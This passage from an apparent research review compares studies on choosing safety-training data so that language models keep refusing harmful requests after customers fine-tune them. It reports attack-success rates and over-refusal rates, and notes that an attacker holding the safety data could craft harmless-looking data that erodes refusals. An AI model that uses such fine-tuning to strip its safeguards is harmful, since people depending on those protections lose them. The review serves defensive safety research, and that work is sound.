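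The choice of source dataset mattered about ten times as much as the choice of subset. With RepNoise-Refusal, a safety dataset of 5,018 examples, average attack success was 25.9% for the full set, 29.5% for a random subset of 2,500 and 25.9% for the 2,500 that Pharmacist selected. The safe responses that guided Pharmacist's selection from BeaverTails also came from the makers of RepNoise-Refusal, so Pharmacist may have partly picked out the BeaverTails examples that most resembled a better dataset.

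The smaller set cut safety training from 3.03 hours to 1.28, but selecting the examples took 3.87 hours. With ordinary fine-tuning, a developer would save time overall only from the third model onward. The researchers suggest that others can download the selected examples and skip this step, but in their tests across models, each model was trained on examples selected using that same model. With slower safety methods, it takes fewer runs to recover the selection time. For RepNoise, a training method with the same name as the dataset, selection saved 5.7 hours on a single run.

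The safety set can also be too small. With T-Vaccine, a method designed to resist harmful fine-tuning, attack success rose from 51.3% with 5,000 examples to 64.3% with 1,000. Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal at any size.

### Safety data that resembles the customer's data

Hsiung and colleagues instead studied whether durability depends on how similar the safety data is to the customer's later training data. They took 7,774 harmful prompts from BeaverTails and used Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses as safe targets. For each customer dataset, they ranked these examples by how similar their last-token hidden states were to those of the customer's examples. They then trained base models on general conversations plus either the most similar, the least similar or randomly selected safety examples.

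The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Llama 2 7B before and after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets: all of Alpaca, and SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries.

| Safety examples | Before | After Alpaca | After SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7,774 | 3.3 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 7.0 | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 random | 6.7 | 41.3 | 36.7 |
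| 5,000 least similar | 6.7 | 39.7 | 35.7 |
| 1,000 most similar | 21.7 | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 random | 21.7 | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 21.3 | 45.3 | 47.7 |

Sets of the same size were almost equally safe at first but differed more after later fine-tuning. The paper's main result is a difference of up to 10.33 percentage points between the most and least similar sets. With 5,000 examples, for instance, Llama 2 13B scored 80.3% against 70.0% after fine-tuning on SAMSum.

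An extended version by Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) adds results for a small Qwen3 model. Across its five models, without any extra defense, the least similar set was safer in 35 of 36 comparisons, by about 6 points on average. The scores suggest about 300 test prompts, so a single gap of that size could be chance, but chance would not produce a gap in the same direction 35 times. Some gaps were much larger, up to 20 points. The least similar set also beat random sets by about 4 points on average.

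The 2026 version also measures how quickly safety disappears. When the customer's data consisted of harmful examples, attack success for models with 1,000 safety examples rose from about 22% to at least 70% within five training steps, regardless of which safety examples were used. After 15 steps, it was 83.3% with the safety set most similar to the customer's data and 78.0% with the least similar. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data passes through the same internal pathways, so the customer's training overwrites the weights that produce refusals. The faster decline with similar data fits this explanation, but they did not test it directly by tracing which weights changed.

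The number of safety examples mattered more than their similarity. On Llama 2 7B, the full set was only about 3 points safer than 5,000 random examples right after safety training, but 9 points safer after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 7 points safer after SAMSum. Testing only at the first stage would have understated the benefit of the extra examples. The full set also meant more training steps, which may partly explain why its safety lasted better.

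Liu and colleagues also tried selecting the least similar examples. Average attack success on BeaverTails was 76.7%, worse than the 65.1% for random examples, although on RepNoise-Refusal the two were about the same. Response quality may explain the conflict with Hsiung and colleagues' results. Every safe target in Hsiung and colleagues' pool came from one well-behaved chat model, whereas BeaverTails' own responses vary in quality, so selecting unusual examples could easily pick bad ones. The similarity measures probably differed as well, because Liu and colleagues' version used less memory than running a 7B model requires.

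These results suggest that a narrow, heavily selected safety set will survive some customers' fine-tuning better than others'. A set made up mostly of role-play jailbreaks might hold up well when a bank fine-tunes the model on account queries, but badly when a game studio fine-tunes it on dialogue. The developer usually can't predict who the customers will be, so a set with broad coverage seems safer. This favors selecting prompts for coverage over hardness, but none of these experiments tested whether a set of hard prompts survives later fine-tuning.

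Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep several safety-trained models and give each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's fine-tuning data. They also recommend keeping safety data private, since an attacker who has it can build a harmless-looking dataset that resembles it. WildJailbreak and STAR-1, however, are both public.

### Adding refusals to the customer's data

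A provider that runs a customer's fine-tuning can mix safety examples into the customer's data. When Hsiung and colleagues added safety examples amounting to 3% of SAMSum, attack success fell from 36.7% to 3.3% for the model originally trained on 5,000 random safety examples. This drop was far larger than any they got by selecting the original safety data.

In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (also titled *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*), Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied which safety examples to add to a customer's fine-tuning data. They used 20,000 Alpaca examples as that data and added 50 to 1,000 of the 2,483 safety examples that Bianchi and colleagues had released.

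Behavior-aware sampling first sorts the safety examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the response refused it. In trials with 50 examples of a single kind, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. A language model then labels the categories of harm, and the method draws equal numbers of refusals from each category. The control was a random draw from all the safety examples, repeated ten times.

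| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attack success, random | Attack success, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With no safety examples, the harm score was 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4, and attack success on disguised prompts from SALAD-Bench was about 58%. Selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples. Based on interpolation between the random results, 150 selected examples worked about as well as 200 random ones, so selection removed the need for about 50 examples from a free public dataset.

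According to the abstract, adding 0.05% more data reduces harmfulness by 41%. The result that matches this reduction is a harm score of 1.39, achieved with 100 examples using a related selection method. But 100 examples are 0.5% of 20,000, so the 0.05% figure looks ten times too small.

Helpfulness, scored by a reward model on ordinary instructions, stayed about the same whichever kind of safety example the researchers added, but over-refusal rose with the number of safety examples. This is a reason to prefer 150 selected examples to 200 random ones only if the selected ones cause fewer needless refusals, which the text does not establish. The method also keeps only refusals, so it discards the examples in which the model answers a harmless request.

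The main experiments seem to use the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has had no safety training. They are therefore closer to a repeat of *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* with better-chosen examples than to a test of whether earlier safety training survives. Results from two models that already had safety training are more relevant. With 100 added examples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a harm score of 0.70 with selection and 0.83 without it, while Qwen2.5-Instruct had 0.97 with selection and 1.09 without it.

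Another experiment may help explain why BeaverTails did so badly in *Pharmacist*. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals to about 3,000 harmful BeaverTails prompts, for about 70 cents per version of the data. Models trained on samples of these refusals were safer at every size than models trained on the responses labeled safe in BeaverTails.

Mixing in safety examples is one of several ways to keep old behavior during new training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) compared methods from continual learning, which studies how models can learn new tasks without losing earlier ones. DER, which stores earlier examples and reuses them, gave the best balance of safety and task performance. Like behavior-aware sampling, DER works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning chooses to use it, so it offers no protection against someone who downloads the weights and doesn't want the safeguards.

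### When the customer selects the data

Customers may also train on only part of their data to save compute. Online data selection does this by scoring examples during training and keeping the highest-scoring ones. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested how this affects safety. They trained an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a pool of about 300,000 examples, which included some refusals, and compared different ways of choosing the 10%. All figures except the task score are percentages.

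| Selection | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 |
| Highest loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 |
| Highest quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 |
| Most diverse | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 |

Selecting the examples with the highest loss, a common way to find hard ones, made the model refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones than random selection did. Yet refusals were 25% more common in the selected data than in the pool, so including more refusals did not guarantee more safety. The method ranked requests of many kinds, not just harmful ones, so the result is a reason for caution about selecting hard examples in general but is not direct evidence against ranking harmful prompts by harmful rate.

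Quality selection had the opposite effect on harmful requests, but it raised over-refusal by half. The selected data contained 47% more refusals than the pool and many more long answers. Task scores were similar, at 70.8 for the loss method and 71.6 for the quality method, so a customer looking only at those scores would have missed an 8-point difference in how often the two models refused harmful requests.

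These side effects were strongest with the smallest selections. Zeng and colleagues combined eight behaviors, including refusals, flattery and answer length, into one measure of how far each model had moved from a counterpart trained on randomly selected data. For loss-based selection, this measure was 0.57 when they kept 1% of the data and 0.29 when they kept 25%. They also tested a correction that penalizes selections whose mix of topics and response styles differs from the full pool's. With 10% of the data, the correction preserved nearly all the gain in task score (71.4), and the model refused 81.9% of harmful requests and 10.5% of harmless ones, close to the results of random selection.
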